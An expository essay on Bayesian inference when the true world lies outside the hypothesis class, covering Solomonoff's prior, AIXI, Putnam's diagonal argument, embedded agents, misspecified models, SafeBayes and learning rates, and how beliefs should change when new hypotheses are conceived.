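Program lengths depend on the machine. Any universal machine can simulate any other by first running a fixed translation program. If that program is 500 bits long, switching machines lengthens the shortest program for a world by at most 500 bits. The limit on extra loss also rises by at most 500 bits, however much data the agent sees.

For two fixed machines, this constant matters less as the sequence gets longer. But Sterkenburg notes that for a given sequence, one can choose two machines whose difference is as large as one likes. A machine with a one-bit command for some bizarre world, for example, gives that world a large weight. Two of these priors need not even converge to the same forecasts on every infinite sequence.

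Sterkenburg also doubts that the success of Solomonoff's prior supports Ockham's razor. With Levin's version of the class, many other computable ways of assigning the weights produce the same family of priors. Solomonoff's prior learns every computable world because it gives each of them some weight, and it isn't clear that simplicity adds anything to this explanation.

### AIXI

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an agent that uses a prior of this kind to choose its actions. Each candidate world is now a program that reads the agent's actions and prints observations and rewards. In the version that Demski and Garrabrant present, AIXI keeps the programs that would have printed exactly what it has seen so far, given what it did. It then evaluates each policy by adding up, over those programs,

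2^(−length of program) × (total reward the program would give if the agent followed the policy)

and takes the next action of the policy with the highest total. In other words, AIXI is Bayes-optimal for Solomonoff's mixture, extended to worlds that respond to actions.

AIXI considers only worlds that a computer could simulate, but no computer could run AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that the universal mixture belongs to its own class of candidate worlds but AIXI does not, so it is doubtful whether a world containing a second AIXI is among those the first one considers.

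### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 Hilary Putnam showed that no computable prior can cover every computable world. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, who had hoped to find a formal method for all inductive reasoning. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof.

Take any computable predictor, meaning a program that reads the bits so far and returns a probability for the next one. Now build a sequence to defeat it:

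1. Run the predictor on the empty history. Make the first bit whichever value it considers less likely, using some fixed rule for ties.
2. Run the predictor on that one bit, and again choose the less likely value for the next bit.
3. Continue in the same way forever.

Because the predictor is a program, this recipe is a program too, so the sequence is computable. Yet the predictor never gives the actual next bit a probability above one half.

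Take Laplace's rule of succession, (h + 1) ÷ (n + 2), as the predictor. With ties going to heads, the recipe produces this:

| Toss | Laplace's probability of heads | Outcome chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | heads |
| 2 | 2/3 | tails |
| 3 | 1/2 | heads |
| 4 | 3/5 | tails |
| 5 | 1/2 | heads |
| 6 | 4/7 | tails |

The outcomes simply alternate. A child would see the pattern, but an agent whose class contains only coins of fixed bias never will.

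The argument applies to any Bayesian agent whose forecasts a computer can calculate. If such an agent's class included every computable world, it would include the one that produces the agent's own defeating sequence, with some weight w above zero. That world assigns probability 1 to every bit of the sequence and so has no loss, which means the agent's total loss could never exceed log₂(1/w). But the agent loses at least 1 bit at every step on this sequence, so its total loss grows without limit. The class must therefore leave out at least one computable world.

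One can repair any particular gap by adding the missing sequence to the class. The enlarged agent can learn that sequence and everything the old agent could, but some other sequence defeats it. Putnam concluded that there can be no cleverest learning machine. Sterkenburg extends the result to learners with access to a device that answers questions no computer can answer. The recipe for constructing a defeating sequence then uses the same device, so the learner still misses some sequence that is computable with the device.

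A program that generates one of these defeating sequences needs only the predictor's own program plus a few instructions for choosing the less likely bit, so it is hardly any longer than the predictor. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, uses this to prove that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of about n. A short program therefore can't be a very general learner, even with unlimited time and data.

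Widening the class therefore can never guarantee realizability for a learner that has to run on a computer. Sterkenburg and de Heide state more generally, in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (2021), that a Bayesian prior cannot include every possible truth, in practice or in theory. The true world may still happen to be in the class, since Putnam's argument doesn't rule that out.

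### Agents inside the world

Demski and Garrabrant give a reason to think that it won't be. They contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he affects only through the controller and sees only on the screen. His mind is large enough to hold every game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to understand, and she is smaller than that world and made of the same material as the rest of it. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Emmy *embedded* and use AIXI as their mathematical model of Alexei.

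Their argument runs roughly as follows:

- To include a world in its class, an agent must hold a complete model of that world.
- An embedded agent is part of the true world, and smaller than it.
- Nothing can hold a complete model of something larger than itself.

The true world is therefore never in an embedded agent's class. *Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that the agent would also have to model itself, which would require a self-model as big as the whole agent.

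If a program counts as a model, a small thing can model a larger one. Conway's Game of Life is an infinite grid of cells, each black or white, in which a cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. The rules fit in a couple of sentences, but the grid can simulate any computer. Self-reference doesn't prevent anyone from writing such a program, since programs can contain a description of their own code. MIRI accepts that an agent might be smaller than the world and still know the true laws of physics and the exact starting conditions.

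But such an agent couldn't do much with this knowledge. To update, it needs the probability of the observation under each world, and it can't run the program far enough to find out. It knows which world it lives in but not everything that world implies, which is called logical uncertainty. To use a world as a hypothesis in Bayesian updating, then, the agent must be able to calculate that world's predictions, and having a short program for a huge world isn't enough if the agent can't run it.

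An agent's small size doesn't always stop it from calculating those predictions, because it only has to predict its own observations, and these can be simple even when the world that produces them is vast. Legg gives the example of a sequence that begins with a billion patternless bits and then contains only 0s. A predictor that always outputs 0 is far simpler than this sequence, yet it is right about every bit after the first billion.

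The same gap affects a more formal version of the argument. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, represent an agent as a finite machine running inside an infinite environment such as the Game of Life. They prove that the agent's memory always limits it, however large, and they design a goal for which the agent does best if it never stops learning. The proof establishes that the agent is small compared with its environment, but the agent would still have very little to predict if the rest of the grid were empty.

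The argument is much stronger when the world reacts to the agent. MIRI describes someone drawing a map of a road that is still being built. The builders will see the map and intend to prove it wrong, so no map can be accurate, however good the mapmaker. Putnam's recipe defeats a predictor in the same way.

Limited computing power makes such situations more common. Flipping a bit takes little computation, so Legg's results also hold when complexity is measured by time or memory. A world that an agent cannot learn to predict needs only slightly more computing power than the agent has. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy argues that an agent has to work with all its hypotheses, so each must take less computing power than the agent itself, and the agent is too big to fit into its own hypothesis space. The same goes for any world, including the one people live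 in, that contains an equally powerful agent whose behaviour matters and has no simpler description.

Kosoy concludes that Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". "Complexity" here means the amount of computing a world requires, whereas Solomonoff's prior penalises the length of the world's program. A very short program may take longer than the age of the universe to produce its next bit. Solomonoff's prior gives such programs plenty of weight, but an agent that has to finish its calculations gives them zero weight, which no evidence can change.

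Suppose that every second bit of a sequence is 0 and that the others come from a process far too hard for the agent to compute. The agent might easily learn the pattern in the 0s. But each hypothesis in an ordinary Bayesian class must also assign probabilities to the other bits, and the agent can only use hypotheses for which these take little computation. So it can't learn the simple half of the sequence without also committing to probabilities for the rest. Kosoy's own remedy is to let a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions, which can leave the probabilities of the difficult bits unspecified.

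### Experts in place of worlds

The main reply to these objections is to treat the members of the class as experts whose performance the learner tries to match, rather than as candidate worlds. The log(1/w) bound holds for any data, so none of the experts has to be a true description of the world. MIRI argues that, on this reading, AIXI assumes that "all possible algorithms are computable, not that the world is".

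Sterkenburg compares this idea to Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can prove in advance that induction will work, but tried to show that it will work if any method does. Solomonoff's predictor does badly on the digits of Ω, but no computable forecaster can learn to predict them either, and it seems unreasonable to ask for better than the best available performance.

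The reply also considerably weakens Kosoy's charge, at least for forecasting. An agent that assigns 50% probability to each value of a difficult bit has a log loss of 1 bit on it. If no expert in its class can do better, the agent has not failed by the reply's standard, and it need not believe that a coin produced the difficult bits.

Putnam's argument still applies. If the experts are all the computable predictors, the mixture that combines them is not computable, so no one could use it. A real learner has to use a smaller group of experts, and will do about as well as the best of them. The guarantee also covers only total loss. Sterkenburg notes that the mixture's forecasts do not always converge to the correct bits when some expert's forecasts do.

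Guarantees about actions are much harder to preserve. A weather forecaster can compare all its experts on the same data, because its choice of expert doesn't affect the weather. An agent sees only the results of the actions it took. If an expert recommended the left-hand path and the agent went right, the agent doesn't observe the rewards that the expert's advice would have earned. It can still score the experts on how well they predicted events along the right-hand path, but an expert can predict those events very well and still be very bad at choosing paths.

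MIRI lists two known results on AIXI's actions, and both assume realizability. The first is that AIXI gets the highest possible expected reward if the environment really is drawn from Solomonoff's distribution, but this is close to being the definition of AIXI. The second concerns a modified agent that repeatedly picks a world at random, according to its posterior, and acts as if that world were the true one. This agent eventually performs about as well as possible in any environment that a computer with access to random bits could simulate. MIRI says "We don't know" whether AIXI would do well without realizability.

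Realizability doesn't guarantee that AIXI acts well, either. Switching universal machines adds at most a constant to a predictor's total log loss, but Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that AIXI has no similar guarantee. For any computable policy, however foolish, they construct a prior that gives some weight to every computable world but a great deal to one in which the first departure from the policy brings zero reward forever. As long as the agent follows the policy, that world's predictions match those of the rest of the mixture, so its weight never falls. AIXI therefore follows the policy for as long as the policy's expected reward stays above a threshold, which can be made arbitrarily close to zero.

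## What happens when the true world is missing from the class

The log(1/w) bound holds even if the true world is missing from the class, but it doesn't determine what the agent will come to believe or how useful its forecasts will be. Both depend on how the class is wrong. Some agents settle on the least bad candidate and do well with it. Others switch between candidates forever, and a few abandon a good candidate.

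### The closest candidate usually wins

The basic result comes from Berk (1966), *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. If the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, which may lie outside the class, then under certain conditions the posterior concentrates on the models in the class with the smallest KL divergence from that distribution.

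To see why, compare two candidates, A and B. Each observation multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of their likelihoods. In logarithms,

log odds of A over B = log prior odds + sum over observations of log(A's probability ÷ B's probability)

The terms in the sum are independent draws of the same random quantity, so by the law of large numbers their average approaches that quantity's expected value under the true distribution. This value is B's expected log loss minus A's, which equals B's KL divergence from the truth minus A's. If A is closer to the truth by d bits per observation, the odds in its favour grow by a factor of roughly 2^(nd) over n observations. The prior odds are fixed, so they soon stop mattering.

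In the earlier puzzle, the coin lands heads one time in five, and the candidate probabilities of heads are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. Their divergences from the truth are 0.28, 0.48 and 1.97 bits per toss. The divergence for 0.5 is about 0.2 bits lower than for 0.6, so a hundred tosses typically shift the odds between them by a factor of around a million in favor of 0.5. The agent becomes certain that the coin is fair only because the other candidates fit the tosses even worse.

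The agent settles on the model that statisticians call the *KL projection* of the truth onto the class, or the pseudo-truth. Its probabilities need not be the numerically closest to the true ones. Suppose a coin lands heads 5% of the time, and the candidates are a fair coin and a coin that always lands tails. The second is off by only 0.05, but it gives heads a probability of zero, so the first heads eliminates it. The agent is left with the fair coin, which is off by 0.45.

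When the list of candidates is finite, the argument requires little more than independent draws and a best candidate with finite expected loss. Infinite classes are harder because some bad candidate may always fit the data best by luck, even if no particular one keeps doing so. Berk therefore had to restrict the class. His *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970) gives conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point, and shows that it does so for exponential models, a family that includes coins and bell curves. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) covers classes with infinitely many parameters, if the class is not too rich and the prior puts enough weight near the closest candidates.

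These results all assume independent observations. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) replaces independence with the weaker assumption that each candidate's log loss per observation, relative to the truth's, converges to a long-run value. One of its examples is a string of 0s and 1s in which the 1s always come in blocks of even length. The candidates are *Markov chains*, which forecast the next symbol from the last k symbols, where k can be any whole number. None of them is right, because the correct forecast after a run of 1s depends on whether the run's length so far is odd or even, and the run may be longer than any fixed memory. But a large enough k gets as close to the truth as one likes, so with a suitable prior the agent keeps shifting weight to chains with longer memories, and the misspecification does little harm.

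Shalizi arrived at these theorems by analogy with natural selection, treating the candidates as competing replicators and likelihood as fitness. The proofs require the prior to suit the data source, so an agent can't confirm from its prior alone that it will converge. They also require the data source to be fixed. When the agent's actions affect the data, the closest candidate may depend on what the agent does. Economists call a steady state of that process a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

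### Three coins that no candidate describes

The first coin is the strictly alternating one on which Laplace's rule failed in Putnam's argument. Its tosses aren't independent, but the frequency of heads settles at one half, so the posterior concentrates on the fair coin. After 10,000 tosses the posterior's standard deviation is only 0.005.

This is a good approximation for some purposes. The agent will predict about 500 heads in the next 1,000 tosses, and there will be exactly 500. But it will also give an even chance that the next two tosses match, although consecutive tosses never do.

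Now suppose the outcomes come in runs that double in length: one heads, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each run, about two thirds of all the tosses so far match the run that has just finished. After the eight tails, for example, 10 of the 15 tosses have been tails, and Laplace's rule gives tails a probability of 11/17, or 0.65. But the next sixteen tosses are all heads. By the end of that run, the agent gives heads a probability of two thirds, and the next thirty-two tosses are all tails.

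The posterior never settles here because the frequency of heads keeps changing. After 1,023 tosses the agent is almost certain that the coin's bias towards heads is within 0.05 of one third, and after 2,047 it is just as certain that the bias is within 0.05 of two thirds. The log loss bound holds throughout, but the agent averages about 0.92 bits per toss, hardly better than guessing. Someone who expected each toss to repeat the last one would be wrong only nine times between the second toss and the 1,023rd.

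In the third case the coin is fair and the tosses are independent, but the only candidates, 0.4 and 0.6, are equally far from the truth. Each heads adds log(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or 0.405 in natural logarithms, to the log odds of the 0.6 coin, and each tails subtracts the same amount. The log odds therefore follow a random walk, which tends to move far from its starting point. After 10,000 tosses, the median difference between the numbers of heads and tails is about 67, which corresponds to odds of hundreds of billions to one in favor of one candidate. The agent has a 91% chance of being more than 99% sure of one candidate by then.

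Which candidate the agent favours is a matter of luck and keeps changing, since the walk returns to zero infinitely often. The returns become rare, however. The favourite has about an even chance of not changing at all between toss 5,000 and toss 10,000, so the agent can look settled. The agent began with exactly the right forecast, because equal weights on 0.4 and 0.6 give heads a probability of one half, but the evidence then moved it away from that forecast.

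Berk's theorem allows for this. It confines the posterior to the set of closest candidates, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never converges within that set. The tie doesn't have to be exact for the agent to favor the wrong coin. If the coin lands heads 51% of the time, the 0.6 coin is slightly closer, and the posterior will eventually concentrate on it. But after 1,000 tosses, there is about a 16% chance that the agent is more than 99% sure of the 0.4 coin.

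*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) reports that in practice the posterior often puts all its weight on one model, which makes the support for that model look overwhelming. Biologists inferring evolutionary trees sometimes get posteriors that look far too confident. Ziheng Yang conjectured in 2007 that near-ties between wrong models cause this overconfidence.

### A regression that abandons its best candidate

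With the fair coin, adding every bias between 0.4 and 0.6 to the class would solve the problem, because the posterior would concentrate near 0.5. But even a rich class with one clearly best model is not always safe. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, tested this on linear regression, one of the most common tools in statistics.

A linear regression predicts an outcome by multiplying each input by a coefficient and adding the results. The standard version treats the remaining error as bell-curve noise with the same spread whatever the inputs. The class in the main experiment contained models using from 0 to 50 of the inputs, and the prior gave substantial weight to the simple ones.

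The experimenters tossed a fair coin to choose how to generate each data point. On one side, the inputs were random, and the outcome was 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs plus noise with a variance of 1/20. On the other, every input and the outcome were exactly 0. These zero points lie exactly on the relationship that the agent is trying to learn, but they have no noise. Every model in the class wrongly assumes that the noise has the same variance at all points.

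The best candidate has the correct four coefficients and a noise variance of 1/40, the average of 1/20 and 0. It has the smallest KL divergence from the truth and the smallest expected squared error in the class, and its noise variance equals its average squared error. But as data came in, the posterior moved to models with more and more inputs. The agent's squared error, averaged over roughly the first 100 data points, was about three times that of the best candidate. The agent also expected smaller errors than it made.

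In a control experiment, noise with the same average variance affected all points equally. Ordinary updating worked very well, and allowing 100 inputs instead of 50 made no difference. With the zero points present, the agent recovered eventually, but it needed much more data with 100 inputs. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that with unlimited inputs it might never recover. They don't prove this for regression, though Grünwald and John Langford had proved a similar result for a more artificial classification problem.

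The design is admittedly "evilly chosen", and it is unclear how often real data behave this way. But the same problems appeared on a smaller scale when the easy points had a little noise instead of being exactly zero. One widely recommended prior worked well until the experimenters increased the proportion of easy points.

### How a mixture can beat every candidate in it

The agent's log loss can't be much worse than the best candidate's, but its squared error can be, because the agent predicts with a mixture of regressions, which need not resemble any regression in the class. The result looks paradoxical because any single candidate in this class with a log loss close to the best also has a squared error close to the best.

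Grünwald and van Ommen illustrate this with a simpler version in which the input is one number between −1 and 1. The right answer is a flat line at zero, and the complex candidates are wavy curves. Half of the data again sit exactly at the origin. The flat-line model has the same noise level everywhere, so its forecast at the origin is needlessly wide. The mixture of complex curves gives a very narrow forecast at the origin and poor forecasts elsewhere. Its advantage in log loss at the origin is larger than its disadvantage at the other points, so Bayes' rule gives the curves more weight even though their predictions are bad.

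The mixture therefore had a lower total log loss than the best candidate. Grünwald and van Ommen call this *hypercompression* because a forecaster's total log loss is also the length of the shortest file into which it could compress the data. If a candidate is true, the probability that the mixture is ahead of it by at least K units at a given time, in natural logarithms, is at most e^(−K). In one run, the mixture was more than 30 units ahead of the best candidate after about 90 data points. Under the agent's own assumptions, the chance of this was less than one in ten trillion.

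Bayes' rule has no step for reacting to such a warning, so statisticians check models separately. For instance, *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (Tesso and Vehtari, 2026) compares each observation with a forecast based on all the others.

Hypercompression can occur only if some average of the candidates is closer to the truth than every individual candidate. Grünwald and van Ommen call misspecification benign when no average is closer. Adding every possible average to the class would guarantee this. For a coin with two candidate biases, that only requires adding the values between them, but for a regression it requires allowing the noise at each input to be any mixture of any number of bell curves, which is impractical.

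### Learning more slowly

Their repair is to keep the class and weaken the data. The update becomes

new weight ∝ old weight × likelihood^η

where η (eta), the *learning rate*, is usually between 0 and 1. A rate of 1 gives Bayes' rule and a rate of 0 means that the agent never learns. At 0.4, two and a half observations move the weights as far as one would normally. Statisticians call the result a generalised, or tempered, posterior.

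The right rate depends on the unknown truth, so the agent has to estimate it. Doing this in the usual Bayesian way fails, because it favours whichever rate gives the mixture the lowest log loss, and hypercompression is exactly what lowers it. Grünwald's *SafeBayes* algorithm changes the score:

1. Choose a set of rates to try. The main experiment used 25, from 1 down to 1/256.
2. For each rate, go through the data in order, updating at that rate.
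3. Before each observation, imagine drawing a single candidate at random from the current posterior and forecasting with it. Record the expected log loss.
4. Use the rate with the lowest total.

On average, no single candidate can beat the best one, so hypercompression does not improve this score. In the wavy-curve example, SafeBayes chose a rate of about 0.4 and its curve stayed close to the flat line. In the main experiment, SafeBayes needed about twice as many data points as in the control, which is as good as one could expect when half of the points carry almost no information.

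SafeBayes has drawbacks. When the model was correct, it did slightly worse than ordinary updating in the main experiment, although it did better in another where the prior expected much larger coefficients than the true ones. It also requires a separate pass through the data for every learning rate. An agent that cares only about log loss should not use it, since hypercompression is then an advantage. The main convergence theorem for SafeBayes doesn't cover these regressions, because it assumes a limit on how much the candidates' probabilities for an observation can differ.

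A moderate rate also doesn't keep the agent undecided when it has to choose between 0.4 and 0.6. At η = 0.4, each toss of the fair coin moves the log odds by 0.162 instead of 0.405, and after 10,000 tosses the median odds are still tens of thousands to one. To stay undecided, the agent would need a rate that shrinks as the data grow, roughly as one over the square root of the number of tosses. Learning theorists use rates that small to protect against the worst case, but they make learning very slow when the data are informative.

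### Error bars of the wrong width

Even when the posterior settles on the closest candidate, its spread is usually wrong. With a correct model and under standard conditions, a 95% interval from the posterior contains the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments once there are enough data. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that when the model is wrong, the interval is still centred correctly but can be far too narrow or far too wide.

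One example is a scale that gives noisy readings of a quantity. Every model in the class has noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the models differ only in the mean. After n readings the posterior has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, no matter how scattered the readings are. If the noise really has a standard deviation of 3, the average reading has a standard deviation of 3/√n across experiments. The agent's 95% interval then contains the true mean only 49% of the time. More data doesn't help, because the width of the interval and the spread of the average shrink at the same rate. If the noise is much smaller than 1, the interval contains the true mean almost every time but is wider than it needs to be.

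Two quantities determine the correct width. V, the curvature of the expected log loss around the best candidate, measures how quickly the loss rises away from that candidate. J, the variance of the slope of the log loss there, measures how much individual observations differ in the direction they push the estimate. An estimate of the best candidate has variance V⁻¹JV⁻¹ ÷ n, called the *sandwich covariance* because J sits between two copies of V⁻¹. The posterior has variance V⁻¹ ÷ n. In a correct model V and J are equal, so the two variances are equal. For the scale, V is 1 and J is 9.

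A learning rate of 1/9 would fix the scale exactly. But if the agent also has a second scale, whose noise has a standard deviation of one third, that scale needs a rate of 9, so no single rate can suit both. Jewson (2026) makes the same point about models with several parameters in general in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, a review of the field. Some newer methods instead adjust the shape of the posterior so that its variance matches the sandwich formula.

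### Choosing what to be wrong about

Jewson's review also answers a question that has hung over the statistician's use of these methods, which is what a posterior means when everyone knows that all the candidates are false. The posterior is the set of weights q that minimises

(average total log loss of the candidates, weighted by q) + (KL divergence of q from the prior)

The posterior is a compromise between fitting the data and staying close to the prior, whether or not any candidate is correct. A learning rate multiplies the data-fit term and so changes how much the data count relative to the prior. Under this interpretation, the weights don't have to be probabilities that a candidate is true, but we have to accept log loss as the right measure of fit.

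Log loss is a poor measure when some of the data are faulty. Suppose that 99% of a scale's readings are scattered around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the rest are recording errors of 1,000. If the class contains only bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, the posterior concentrates on curves centered near 10, where there are no readings, and keeps narrowing as data accumulate. Log loss grows without limit as the probability assigned to an observation approaches zero, so the agent will fit almost all of the data badly to reduce the enormous loss on a few points.

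The traditional remedy is to use a model that makes extreme readings less surprising. If the posterior is defined as the solution to a minimisation problem, one can also replace log loss with another loss, such as the number of misclassified cases or a penalty that grows more slowly for outliers. The best candidate depends on the loss. A new loss also has no natural scale. Doubling it leaves the best candidate unchanged but makes the agent more confident, so the user has to set a learning rate. Methods for setting it include matching the posterior to the results of resampling the data and tuning the rate directly so that intervals contain the target as often as they should.

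Jewson describes the field as new and fast-moving, and none of the methods has become standard. They all use a single prior, whereas Kosoy favours credal sets. A more accurate model would often be better than any of these methods, but even a very complex model may be misspecified. More data generally doesn't fix a wrong model the way it fixes a poor prior.

### When the best approximation is good enough

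Many successful methods use models that nobody believes. For years, language software predicted each word from the previous three, as if nothing earlier mattered. Spam filters and file compressors also rely on plainly false assumptions. Grünwald and van Ommen challenge strict Bayesians to explain why this works when the priors don't express anyone's beliefs. They also challenge strict critics of Bayesian methods to find something better.

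The case for updating over a class that lacks the true world depends on the task. For compressing data, ordinary updating is safe with any class, because file length is log loss and the agent is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best model in its class. For predicting outcomes in a linear regression with small squared error, the best model in the class is also good enough, but the agent may need a lower learning rate to find it. If low log loss doesn't imply good performance on the task, even finding the closest model may not help.

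Decisions with rare, large stakes are often of this last kind. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 2 and pays 1,000,000 with probability one in a thousand, so it is worth 1,000 on average. A candidate that assigns winning a probability of one in a million predicts worse than the true model by less than 0.01 bits per draw on average. If that is the closest candidate in the class, the agent will come to value the ticket at 1 and refuse to buy it.

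MIRI's list of things that can go wrong without realizability includes bad estimates of averages, bad estimates of hidden quantities, and failures to identify causes. Estimates of hidden quantities can be wrong even when the forecasts are as good as possible. Suppose a thermometer always reads two degrees too high, and every candidate model assumes that it is accurate on average. The agent will learn to predict the next reading as well as anyone could, but its estimate of the temperature will stay two degrees too high.

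## Hypotheses that nobody had thought of

A person using that thermometer might eventually suspect that it is faulty, but the agent never will, because updating cannot add a world to its class.

People often add hypotheses in the middle of an investigation. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New theory about old evidence*, imagine a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each one for salmonella. She considers two hypotheses. If the kitchen takes the proper precautions, each dish has a 1% chance of infection. If it doesn't, the chance is 20%. All five test strips turn positive. The probability of this is one in ten billion if the kitchen is careful and one in 3,125 if it is careless, so an inspector who started out undecided should now be 99.99997% sure that the kitchen is careless. Instead, she thinks of a third hypothesis, that the strips are contaminated.

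### New theories and old evidence

Bayesian updating has difficulty accommodating a hypothesis that nobody had thought of before. Philosophers call this the problem of new theories. It is closely related to the problem of old evidence, which Clark Glymour raised in 1980.

The standard example is Mercury's orbit. By the 1880s, astronomers knew that it rotates about 43 arcseconds per century faster than Newton's theory could explain (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In November 1915, Albert Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for this difference, and physicists took the match as strong evidence for the new theory. But they had been sure of the anomaly for decades. Conditioning on something that already has a probability of 1 changes no probabilities, so it is hard to see how the anomaly could have raised the probability of general relativity.

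In 1983 Daniel Garber suggested that physicists learned in 1915 that general relativity implies the anomaly. His answer requires giving up logical omniscience, the assumption that an agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Wenmackers and Romeijn are sympathetic but point out that it works only for an agent that already has the theory in its class. Before Einstein, nobody had assigned general relativity a probability, so a discovery could not raise it. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore start with the problem of new theories, which John Earman had also stressed in 1992.

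### A hypothesis that means "something else"

Abner Shimony proposed in 1970 that scientists also assign a probability to a *catch-all*, the hypothesis that none of the theories formulated so far is true. When someone thinks of a new theory, scientists give it part of the catch-all's probability. Earman called this "shaving off".

The trouble begins when data arrive, because Bayes' rule needs to know how probable the data are if the catch-all is true. Suppose the inspector had given "something else" a prior of 0.01 and split the rest equally between her two hypotheses. Her conclusion after five positive tests depends almost entirely on a number that she has no obvious way to choose:

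| Probability of five positives under "something else" | Posterior probability of "something else" |
|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.00006 |
| 1/32, as for five fair coin tosses | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.98 |

The catch-all hypothesis, "something else", includes contaminated strips, which make five positives certain, and strips that can never turn positive, which make five positives impossible. Its likelihood is an average over theories that nobody has formulated or assigned weights to. Shimony himself advised against giving the catch-all a numerical prior.

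### Making room for a newcomer

Wenmackers and Romeijn turn this advice into a system that they call *open-minded Bayesianism*. The agent admits that the catch-all has some probability but never says how much. Most of the time it ignores the catch-all and calculates as if the truth were among its current candidates. When a new hypothesis arrives, the agent does the following:

1. Choose a prior for the newcomer, as if it had been on the list from the start.
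2. Shrink the old priors by a common factor to make room.
3. Update all the priors on the data collected so far.

The second step preserves the ratios among the old hypotheses. If two hypotheses have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and a new one gets 0.2, the old ones share the remaining 0.8 and drop to 0.48 and 0.32. The first is still 1.5 times as probable as the second.

If the inspector gives the three hypotheses equal priors, then after five positive tests contaminated strips have a probability of 0.9997 and a careless kitchen has 0.0003. The old evidence now strongly supports the new theory. A careless kitchen is still about three million times as probable as a careful one. The result doesn't depend on a generous prior for contamination, because even if she had considered it a thousand times less likely than a careless kitchen, the odds would now favour it by about three to one.

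These probabilities, however, are all conditional on the true hypothesis being on the current list. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this limitation. Their agent can say which candidate has the most support but not how likely it is to be true, which is a problem for an inspector who has to decide whether to close the restaurant.

### When the old ratios should change

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed essentially the same rule about ratios in 2013 and called it *reverse Bayesianism*. They meant it to apply to awareness growth in general, which is when someone considers a possibility for the first time. The rule seems natural, since thinking of a third option shouldn't favour one of the first two over the other.

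Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that becoming aware of a new hypothesis should sometimes change the relative probabilities of the old ones. In one of their examples, your partner claims to be working late, but you see her enter your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Then someone points out that your birthday is coming up and that they may be planning a surprise party. This possibility, which you had not thought of, makes an affair less probable relative to a warm friendship.

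To see why the ratio changes, suppose you originally gave an affair a probability of 0.05 and friendship 0.95. If they were having an affair, the probability of such a visit would be 0.2. You could think of no innocent reason for the visit, so you put its probability under friendship at 0.001. The visit then makes an affair 91% likely. Once you think of the party, the probability of the visit under friendship rises to, say, 0.02, and the probability of an affair falls to 34%.

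The party changed what one of the old hypotheses predicts. A world's predictions can't change like this, because a world in the sense used so far already assigns a probability to every observation. "They are friends" is a loose collection of worlds, and the party added one to it. Steele and Stefánsson allow that the rule may be defensible in restricted settings such as Wenmackers and Romeijn's, where the hypotheses are rival scientific theories, but they object to treating it as a general requirement of rationality.

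A defender can reply that, in the example, you first become aware of the party, which leaves the ratios unchanged, and then learn something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson consider this reply artificial because there is no new evidence to explain the second step.

The rule has even stranger results when the old propositions overlap. Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, retells an example from Anna Mahtani. You are staying with Bob, who is a tenant, and hear someone singing in the shower. You think it is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord, so "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" each have a probability of one half. Then you realise there may be another tenant. If the two propositions must stay equally probable, you must give zero probability to the other tenant being the singer.

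### Refining the possibilities

In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson (2024) argues that awareness growth requires no change to the standard theory, contrary to the critics of reverse Bayesianism and most of its defenders. In the standard theory, the full set of possibilities never changes. Someone who wonders whether a wrapped book is a novel or a collection of poems, and has never heard of short stories, still has a region of possibilities in which it is neither. Hearing about short stories splits that region in two. On this view, awareness growth always consists of drawing finer distinctions, and the catch-all is the part of the set that the agent has not yet divided.

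For this to work, the catch-all needs a probability, and critics say nobody could have a basis for choosing one. De Canson answers that we can know a lot about a hypothesis without knowing its content. If the person who gave you the book loves experimental literature, the book may well be something other than a novel or poems. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed has reason to expect today's theories to fail too. Ordinary hypotheses can also be obscure. Someone with no training in physics may understand "supersymmetry" no better than "some other theory".

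This is a good answer to the claim that a catch-all can never have a reasonable probability, but it helps the inspector less. She may know from experience that one investigation in a hundred involves something unexpected, which would justify her prior of 0.01. She would still need to know how often something unexpected produces five positive tests.

Steele and Stefánsson have a different objection. To define "everything else", an agent needs some grasp of the complete set of possibilities, and it is unclear how it could have one. In their own model, an agent whose awareness grows replaces its whole set of possibilities with a new one. But they agree that people can expect surprises. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, they describe a conservationist in 1920s Australia deciding whether to release a moth to control the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She considers only whether the moth will eat the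 cactus, not whether it might become a pest itself. The real moth did eradicate the cactus, but some other species introduced to control pests in Australia did harm. Someone who knows this history can expect a new technology to have effects that nobody has thought of, without being able to name them.

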